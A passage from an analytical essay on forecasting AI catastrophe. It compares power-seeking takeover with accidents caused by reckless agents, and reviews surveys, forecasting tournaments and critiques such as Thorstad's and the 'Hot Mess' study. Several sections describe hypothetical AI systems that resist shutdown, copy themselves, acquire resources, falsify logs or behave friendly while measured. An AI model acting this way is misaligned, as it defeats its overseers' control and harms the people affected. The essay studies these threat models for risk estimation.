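Several researchers have tried to support the idea of convergence with mathematical proofs. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the proofs don't establish what the case for existential risk requires. He separates three easily confused claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would actually pursue these things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

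Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI agent might have similar reservations. He adds that many of the theorems assume very little about the people who design AI systems and concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. The results of randomly chosen objectives are weak evidence about the results of objectives that designers have chosen with some care.

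Much of this criticism is about P. A forecaster can argue that N is small without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since a catastrophe counts towards P whenever the system was actively trying to gain or keep power, however modestly. Some of the theorems support modest claims of this kind. Thorstad notes that the work of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown, and resisting shutdown is already power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. But a developer may train specifically against resisting shutdown, and a forecaster can't predict how well that will work from a theorem that leaves out designers.

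The bank example is also least reassuring about reckless agents. Thorstad refrains from robbery because he cares about the people it would hurt. A reckless agent gives such harm little or no weight, so it lacks this restraint. Another model he discusses, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions among which a superintelligent agent allocates resources. Roughly, the agent is willing to drain regions it is indifferent to, so its indifference makes it both destructive and acquisitive.

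Carlsmith notes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends on how hard it is to get, and a capable agent with few scruples would find it easy. Convergence is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that strategic planners with no concern for harm will end up in P. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of agents that are careless about side effects but have learned to obey instructions and accept shutdown.

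### Failures that resemble industrial accidents

An experimental study seems at first to favour a larger N. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

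Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The share of error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1. For a coding task, the researchers recorded which automated tests the model's program passed. With a single test, the calculation works out as follows:

| How often the model fails the test | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
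|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software and responded to questions about AI safety. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

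In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This partly reflects difficulty, since models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts had markedly higher error-incoherence.

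In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In the search task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI system coherently pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

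These accidents differ from N, however. The agent in version two of the chemical-plant case would turn off the refrigeration every time, because its objectives include only cost. Its error is nearly all bias, as is the error of a system that reliably deceives its operators to stay in control. The distracted reactor operator's error looks more like a failure of competence, which belongs outside M. A shift from bias to variance could therefore reduce both P and N.

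Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate the errors of very capable models as other kinds of error shrink. Flawed objectives are probably the main source of reckless agents, and the experiments hardly tested such objectives.

RobertM strongly criticized the study in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objected that "incoherence" here means something much narrower than the ordinary word. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would score as highly incoherent, yet it might be extremely competent and dangerous. He also thought the experiments gave almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

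Two people who had worked on the study replied in the discussion. One agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The other apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had revised, but defended the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors as "extremely robust". This researcher also argued that a scheming system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its designers didn't want. In an exchange with a different commenter, RobertM suggested that a schemer could look incoherent but friendly while someone was measuring it.

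One commenter thought the main result trivial, because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks. That explanation isn't sufficient, because on a single test in the coding measure, failing more often lowers the error-incoherence, as in the table. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a better explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one. The pattern might then come from the questions and not from the models. This fits the multiple-choice results better than the coding results, which involve no list of answers.

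If the pattern is real, it partly supports containment, because erratic failures are less likely than a shared flaw in the objective to affect every copy of a system in the same way at once. But inconsistency doesn't make any single failure slower or easier to reverse. Hägele and colleagues also point out that the simplest remedy, averaging over many attempts, is often impractical for agents in the real world because they can't undo their actions.

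### How small N has to be

Whether a forecaster can neglect the risk of catastrophe without power-seeking (N) depends on the size of the risk from power-seeking (P). Suppose N is 0.5 per cent. Carlsmith puts P at 5 per cent, so including N raises the total to 5.5 per cent, a difference well within his uncertainty, and N is about 9 per cent of that total. With the superforecasters' median P of 1 per cent, the total is 1.5 per cent and N makes up a third of it.

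The same N may not suit both forecasters. The superforecasters' estimate may be low because they trust humans to regain control after serious damage. If so, they have more reason to expect humans to regain control of systems that don't resist. But that trust would not apply to a fault that does its damage before anyone can respond. A forecaster who expects companies to give thousands of copies of one agent control over power grids or chemical plants would need a separate estimate of N, however unlikely an AI takeover seemed.

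## Estimates of misalignment or loss of control in general

Several of the best-known estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe include catastrophes without power-seeking but don't estimate them separately. They concern unaligned AI, systems that fail to do what people intended, or human inability to control AI, none of which requires the system to seek power. Two forecasters could therefore give the same number even if one had reckless agents in mind and the other was thinking only of takeovers.

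The second version of the chemical-plant case is a convenient test of each wording. Its agent disables the refrigeration to save money, hides nothing and would let anyone switch it off. Suppose copies of this agent run dangerous plants all over the world, and the resulting chemical releases cause human extinction.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, more than half of his 1 in 6 for all causes together. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) also gives his estimates for nuclear war and climate change, about 1 in 1,000 each. Ord means his estimates as orders of magnitude and thinks each could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so his figure for AI is compatible with a risk of about 3 to 30 per cent.

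Taken literally, Ord's label "unaligned" covers the chemical-plant agents. Their objectives gave no weight to the people living nearby, which is not what the company wanted, and extinction is an existential catastrophe. But Ord doesn't say exactly which catastrophes the label includes, and his reasoning for the 1 in 10 estimate concerns a different scenario. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of AI experts, that there is roughly a 1 in 2 chance within the century of AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. If that happens, he argues, nobody should be shocked if those agents "inherit our future", especially as aligning them looks hard. His estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if such agents are developed.

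Ord describes one route in detail, a takeover. A system whose reward does not match human values works out that people would switch it off or change its goals, so it resists them. It gets onto the internet, copies itself, and acquires money, computing power and influence until humanity cannot take back control. All of this is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Ord's 1 in 10 therefore seems to be an estimate of M that he reached by thinking about P.

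If Ord did consider reckless agents, he might not have counted them here. His table of risks also has entries for unforeseen dangers from human activity (1 in 30) and other dangers of human origin (1 in 50). A disaster at thousands of automated chemical plants could plausibly belong to either.

People who repeat the figure sometimes narrow it. The forum thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* treats it as the likelihood that humanity will "die this century" because of AI. Ord's figure also covers futures in which people live on under AI systems they can't remove. Leaving those out would reduce P, and would probably reduce N by less, since a reckless agent would ruin the future mainly by destroying things. One reply compared Ord's figure with the results of a survey by Rob Bensinger, whose wording is much closer to M.

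### Bensinger's survey of AI risk researchers

In May 2021 Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and some had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. The second question was about the probability that the future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 30 per cent and the mean was about 40 per cent.

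The chemical-plant agents would almost certainly count under these estimates. The company wanted lower costs and presumably also wanted the town to survive, but the agents optimised only for cost. They had no intention of gaining power.

The wording also covers many other cases, though. An agent that misread a sensor, as in version one of the case, also failed to do what its deployers wanted, so some answers may include failures of competence, which M excludes. The outcome is also broader than existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, which requires the loss of most of humanity's potential, with very little left. Bensinger said in the discussion that he would count the loss of 10 per cent of the galaxies humanity could otherwise reach. He had left the threshold vague on purpose because he thought many AI catastrophes would be extreme enough to make such details unimportant.

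Respondents' comments show that they read the question differently. One who answered 50 per cent included futures in which AI never becomes advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes, and would have said about 15 per cent on a narrower reading. Another who answered 50 per cent included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI system to satisfy properly, so the system shapes them into something arbitrary and satisfies that instead. A third found the phrase "drastically less" confusing, because the future could be far better than the present and still fall far short of what was possible. That respondent answered 20 per cent as a compromise between the two readings.

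The survey's first question asked about the same outcome but named a different cause, "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median was 20 per cent, ten points below the median for the second question. That difference is not an estimate of N, because respondents who explained the gap between their own two answers mentioned developers who fail to apply the research, or competition that makes safe systems too costly to use. The chemical-plant disaster could also count under both questions, because better research might have produced a more careful agent.

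The answers also varied greatly by employer. The median on the second question was 70 per cent among respondents from MIRI and 26 per cent among those from OpenAI. Another survey of AI risk researchers that year, with 75 respondents, asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including misuse. Its median was 10 per cent and its mean 23 per cent. Bensinger called this especially striking because the broader question had received lower estimates.

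He and one of the people who ran the other survey suggested several reasons. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in his survey, and 1 of 43 in the other. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the survey organisers mean much the same by both. The other survey was also multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Together, these factors could easily outweigh the effect of respondents' views on accidents without power-seeking.

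### AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to its general question about extinction was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier.

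Survey invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about a tenth of them answered. According to the survey paper, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the general question, gives its 2023 wording. Respondents gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question sets no time limit and no requirement about motive or design. The chemical-plant disaster counts if it ends in extinction, and so does a plague that a terrorist designs with an AI system's help, or a war that AI weapons make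 deadlier. The result is an estimate of all or nearly all existential risk from AI, and M is only one part of that risk.

AI Impacts does distinguish between such routes on its wiki page *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, which has separate entries for malign AI agents that take control of the future, bad human actors empowered by AI, destructive competition, and AI work that is "misdirected" and causes destruction nobody wanted. The last entry comes closest to N, but its examples are new weapons and other hazardous technologies that people use in error. A reckless agent falls between that entry and the first. The survey's probability questions don't use these divisions, although respondents separately rate their concern about various scenarios.

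One version of the question does name a cause for the same outcome, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". "Inability" is stricter than "loss of control", the phrase Good Judgment used with its superforecasters, so respondents had even more reason to leave out version two of the chemical-plant case. Version three, with its falsified temperature log, fits much better. If anything, this wording leans towards P.

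An event with a named cause cannot be more probable than the same event from any AI-related cause, so the control question should have drawn the lower answers. In both rounds for which separate medians are available, it drew the higher ones (medians in per cent):

| Round | Respondents in the whole round | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | The same, from inability to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|
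| 2022 | 738 | 5 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10 | – |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, so the result doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 round answered the general version. When the pattern first appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise between the groups, but that explanation became less convincing when a much larger survey produced the same two medians a year later.

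AI Impacts' other explanation was the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely an event is by how well it matches a familiar picture. People who use it may rate a specific story as more probable than a general category that includes it. Respondents asked about "AI advances" have to think of their own route to extinction, and some will not think of a convincing one, while those asked about "human inability to control" AI are given a route that most of them have heard of.

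The gap is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few respondents change their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A median of 10 per cent requires at least half of the answers to be that high, and the share was at most 51 per cent, so the median for the control question must have only just reached 10.

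For 2024, Portfolio combines the general question with two other versions. The mean of all 1,489 answers was 18.2 per cent, and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The general question alone had a mean of 18.3 per cent, so the other two versions together must have averaged about 18 per cent. If one of them again had a higher mean than the general question, the other must have had a lower one.

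Subtracting the median for loss of control from the median for overall risk does not isolate the risk without loss of control, and for 2022 and 2023 it gives minus five percentage points. Even if the answers were consistent, the difference would combine N with misuse and war, and would omit any reckless agents that respondents had counted as a failure of control.

In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts treats the similarity of the answers as a strength. Every respondent who finished the 2023 survey gave a probability for something like extinction in two ways, and the medians for all four wordings were 5 or 10 per cent. One of the four is an older question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. In the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the median chance that these would be "extremely bad", with human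 extinction as the example, was also 5 per cent. (The medians for the five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, add up to only 80 per cent.)

The answers hardly change with what the questions cover, which is reassuring for a reader who wants a rough total but less so for one who wants estimates of the parts. A researcher who gives 5 or 10 per cent whether asked about all AI advances or only uncontrollable systems probably has no separate estimate for reckless agents.

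The choice of respondents has a much larger effect than these differences in wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent among people surveyed before a talk on the subject at Harvard. The mean for the AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2 per cent. The comparison is loose because the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later and was asked a slightly different question.

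Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction encourages the belief that AI threatens human existence. If that is right, the totals are too high. The accident share is probably too low, because a question about "disempowerment" is more likely to bring to mind a takeover than a chemical leak, and so probably inflates P by a larger proportion than N.

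### Christiano's breakdown

Estimates given in interviews often come with even less context. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two from a recent series of videos by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Neither estimate is broken down to show how much of the risk comes from systems that seek power.

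Paul Christiano had a similar problem in 2023, when he quoted some probabilities on a podcast and saw people misinterpret them. He responded by publishing a breakdown that separates AI takeover from other disasters around the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. His figures, rearranged so that the categories do not overlap, are:

| Outcome within about ten years of powerful AI | Probability (%) |
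|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11 |
| AI takeover, and most humans do not die | 11 |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9 |
| No takeover or mass death, but humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15 |
| Total | 46 |

If Christiano's estimates include N, it is probably in the 9 per cent, which covers deaths for "non-takeover reasons". Deaths caused by the chemical-plant agents would belong there if the agents killed most of humanity without taking over. Christiano's own examples are more destructive war and terrorism, and he says the deaths might follow directly from building AI or happen during a period of rapid change soon afterwards. He doesn't mention accidents with misaligned systems. They fit the category only because it is defined by the absence of takeover, and he doesn't indicate how much of the 9 per cent they make up, if any.

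Much of the 9 per cent may not involve misalignment. Christiano says there is a good chance that AI and other technologies speed up change so much that something else kills people shortly afterwards, and that he would not call this dying "from AI". A war between states with new weapons could account for most of the 9 per cent even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted.

The 15 per cent covers an even wider mix of cases. His examples are humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. A misaligned but passive system could contribute to any of these, for instance by giving governments persuasive bad advice, and so could people acting without any misaligned AI.

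Some of N may also be inside Christiano's 22 per cent for takeover. He defines a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. That could happen because the systems fought for control, or because people handed over one decision after another to systems that never tried to gain or keep power. The second route would count as a takeover in his breakdown, but it would also belong to N if it ended in existential catastrophe. His figures therefore don't give an upper limit on N without an assumption about how often control passes to AI systems in this way.

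The difference between death and extinction matters less here. By "most humans die" Christiano means that more than half do, which some civilisations might survive. He later said that he had treated this as roughly equal to extinction in the non-takeover case, and wasn't sure exactly what his view was. He also asked readers to treat all the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that his number for the same question might be 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Only one estimate, a 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job. The other 7 points of takeover risk come from later systems that AI itself builds. He had thought about the 9 per cent only in passing.

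A commenter who gave similar odds of takeover, 24 per cent, was more sceptical of catastrophe by any other route. The commenter thought the world "really robust" and expected that derailing it would take active effort, which is the containment argument in brief. The commenter also gave 33 per cent to futures that fit none of the categories well. Christiano partly agreed, considering the world reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures that nothing outside would correct.

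His more recent public statements are also hard to divide. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). As in the superforecasters' question, "loss of control" could cover a reckless agent as well as an AI takeover, although in 2023 he would have put the two in different categories.

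## Forecasts defined by deaths rather than by cause

"Loss of control" means different things to different forecasters, and so does "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by setting a number of deaths and asking only whether AI caused them. A reckless AI agent then counts the same as an AI takeover if it kills enough people.

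The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament was separate from the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report.

### The tournament's design and results

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. They refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasoning.

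Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for questions that ran beyond 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will answer and earn more for getting closer. This rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may be wrong. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters did better at it only because they predicted other superforecasters well. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

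The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The medians for 2100 were as follows (in per cent):

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13 | 0.38 | 18 |
| AI experts (30 and 29) | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82 | 0.088 | 5 |
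| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts (5) | 3 | 0.24 | 8 |

Hadshar compares the tournament's median forecasts for catastrophe with Carlsmith's figure of about 14 per cent for high-impact power-seeking. The two cover very different outcomes, because Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage could be met with few deaths, whereas the tournament's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The tournament's questions also don't require power-seeking.

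### Which deaths AI causes

The extinction question concerned the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". This wording doesn't mention the system's motives or whether anyone had lost control of it. If copies of the agent in version two of the chemical-plant case killed nearly everyone, that outcome would count.

Disasters in which humans also play a part depend on how strictly a forecaster reads "cause". On a loose reading, AI causes any deaths that would not have happened without it. The institute later used a stricter phrase in a different study. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, required AI to be "a proximate cause" of the fall in population. Lawyers use the term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it, and "a" leaves room for other causes. The two readings treat some cases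 differently:

| Disaster | Loose reading | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless agents release toxic gas from plants all over the world | Counts | Counts |
| A terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, then grows and releases it | Counts if the terrorist could not have managed alone | Doubtful, since the terrorist's own acts come in between |
| An AI warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and a state launches its own | Counts | Probably counts |
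| A state attacks a rival because it fears falling behind in AI | Counts | Probably does not count |

The reckless agents count under either reading. A looser reading adds misuse and war to the total but no more accidents, so N is a smaller share of it.

The teams' summaries of their arguments give some idea of what the forecasters had in mind. Hadshar lists bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the ways AI might kill so many people. Some participants worried about armed forces relying on AI for strategic planning without understanding it, so at least some of the forecasts included war.

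A few of the stories come close to describing a reckless agent. In one, an AI system lowers the level of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without regard for the living things that need it. In another, it cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either project would probably take long enough for people to try to stop it, and a system that fought them off would be seeking power. Most of the other motives on Hadshar's list involve power-seeking from the start: preventing shutdown, using up resources that humans need, and fighting other AI systems for resources.

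On the other side, some participants argued that AI systems would have no ill intent. This is a reason to doubt a deliberate attack, but the agent at the chemical plant had no ill intent towards the town either. Anyone who gave a low forecast for this reason may not have considered N.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070. The question no longer specified a cause. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, and the AI experts' medians were 6 and 7 per cent. Hadshar presents these as estimates of extinction risk from AI, but read literally they also include extinction from other causes, such as an asteroid impact.

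### Between catastrophe and extinction

The catastrophe median is 1.75 percentage points above the extinction median for superforecasters, and 9 points above it for AI experts. For a single forecaster, the difference is the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves at least 5,000 survivors, because humanity could not fall below 5,000 people by 2100 without a catastrophe on the way. If fewer than 10 per cent of people died in every five-year period from 2022, about a fifth of the population would still be alive in 2100 even without any births. The difference between two medians only approximates that probability.

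It is not an estimate of N, though, as some invented disasters show:

| Disaster before 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Part of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agents kill 15% of humanity, and civilisation recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Reckless agents kill 15% of humanity, and civilisation never recovers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reckless agents kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless agents kill 1% of humanity a year for 30 years, and civilisation never recovers | No | No | Yes |
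| A terrorist's AI-designed plague kills 15% of humanity | Yes, on the loose reading | No | No |
| A power-seeking AI system kills 15% of humanity and takes over for good | Yes | No | No |
| A power-seeking AI system takes over for good without killing anyone | No | No | No |

The gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts includes recoverable accidents, misuse, war and some takeovers, but excludes accidents that kill everyone. N could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap.

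The catastrophe figure itself is more useful because it can serve as an upper limit on N. If a reckless agent could ruin humanity's future only by killing more than a tenth of the population within five years, N could be no higher than the probability of catastrophe. The limit also holds for medians, because if each forecaster's N is at or below their own figure for catastrophe, the median N is at or below the median for catastrophe. If deaths are required in this way, N by 2100 is at most 2.13 per cent for the median superforecaster and 12 per cent for the median AI expert. The limit is probably far too high, since N would reach it only if every AI catastrophe were an accident that ruined the future. It also doesn't hold for slow disasters like the one in the fourth row, so anyone who takes Kasirzadeh's accumulating damage seriously would have to raise it.

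Superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent and nuclear extinction at 0.074 per cent, so they expected about 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. For AI the proportion was 18 per cent. If they had thought of AI catastrophes only as nuclear wars that AI had hastened, the two proportions should have been similar. If the medians were one person's answers, that person would have had to expect at least about a sixth of AI catastrophes to be of some deadlier kind. The forecasts do not show whether that kind was, say, a system that hunts down survivors or one that carelessly ruins the atmosphere. The best-scoring superforecasters expected only 5 per cent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, so their forecasts require far fewer of the deadlier kind.

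Killing nearly everyone is hard. A researcher at the policy research organisation RAND argues in Scientific American that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave enough people to rebuild the species. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's threshold. The researcher still considers pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone who caught them.

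Tournament participants similarly argued that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. One team inferred that extinction would require a system explicitly aimed at causing it. If so, the extinction question excludes a larger share of accidents than of deliberate attacks, and accidents should make up a smaller share of the 0.38 per cent than of the 2.13 per cent. The oxygen scenario is an exception, since people on remote islands breathe the same air as everyone else.

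### Odds, percentages and track records

The institute also surveyed the public, and the answers depended on the response format. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds.

The questions also came with different examples of familiar probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought that 0.1 per cent feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, although they are equal. Another expected the examples to matter more than the format, particularly if they were of very rare events.

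An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

This is a particular problem for N, which may be a small part of a small total. A forecaster might put P at 1 per cent and think an accident without power-seeking is possible but extremely unlikely, at perhaps 1 in 100,000. On a form that asks for percentages, they might write 0.1 for the accident because it looks tiny, which would raise the accident share of the total from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

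The choice of participants also affects the totals. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to one commenter, 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

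Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 shorter-run tournament questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's article on the same results, reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk.

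### Later studies by the institute

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about it in April and May 2023. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned expert at 20 per cent.

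Their definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. It therefore includes some reckless disasters with survivors, which the tournament's extinction question did not count. It excludes a takeover in which billions of people survive in a rich world that AI systems control. Compared with Ord's definition, it probably excludes more of P than of N.

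The participants also answered a survey about the next thousand years, and this one did divide extinction by cause, according to whether AI brought it about intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse. It also covered misalignment halving the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median total for all these outcomes was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned experts. Neither total can substitute for M, because both include misuse and disasters from which humanity might recover.

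"Unintentional" extinction is close to N but not the same. An AI system that seized the world's farmland for solar panels might starve everyone without meaning to, but it would have been seeking power. Conversely, an agent with a flawed objective might kill people on purpose without trying to protect itself.

Some of the participants' other answers suggest that they cared about harm whatever its motive. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Evidence that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown would raise it slightly less, to 1 per cent. War was also hard to separate from AI risk. If two major powers officially went to war for at least a year by 2030, the median concerned expert's estimate would rise from 25 to 40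 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues looked for early signs of extinction from AI. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how each possible answer to a question would change their probability of extinction. The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster would expect to learn from it, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing whether extinction happens.

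In a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites, the most informative question, scoring 6.3 per cent, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. A question about AI systems restricting people's lives, for instance by freezing the assets of 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6 per cent. A badly designed fraud detector could do that without seeking power. A question about developers having to disable an expensive system because it sought power scored 1.6 per cent.

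These eight forecasters apparently expected to learn more from the harm AI does, and from how well people respond to it, than from whether it seeks power. This fits the containment argument, in which whether an accident becomes permanent depends on the response. But questions about more likely events also score higher, so the score doesn't measure how dangerous the forecasters thought each kind of behaviour was. The study also doesn't break down the probability of extinction by cause.

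### Metaculus and AI failures

On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, a question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The series uses the same threshold as the tournament, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity. After 368 people had answered, the median forecast was 35 per cent and the mean was 40 per cent. These figures are conditional on a catastrophe, so they aren't comparable with the tournament's 2.13 or 12 per cent.

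"Failure-mode" seems narrower than "AI will cause". An AI system that designs a plague exactly as a terrorist asked has not failed in the ordinary sense. A takeover would be a failure, as would version two of the chemical-plant case and the misread sensor in version one. The "failure-mode" wording is therefore closer to M than the tournament's, although it also includes failures of competence.

Hadshar also quotes unconditional figures from Metaculus for 2100: 3.99 per cent for a catastrophe due to an AI failure and 1.9 per cent for extinction. The extinction figure is nearly half the catastrophe figure, compared with 18 per cent among the tournament's superforecasters. Leaving out misuse and war, which people are more likely to survive, would raise this share. The Metaculus forecasters may also disagree with the superforecasters about how deadly AI is.

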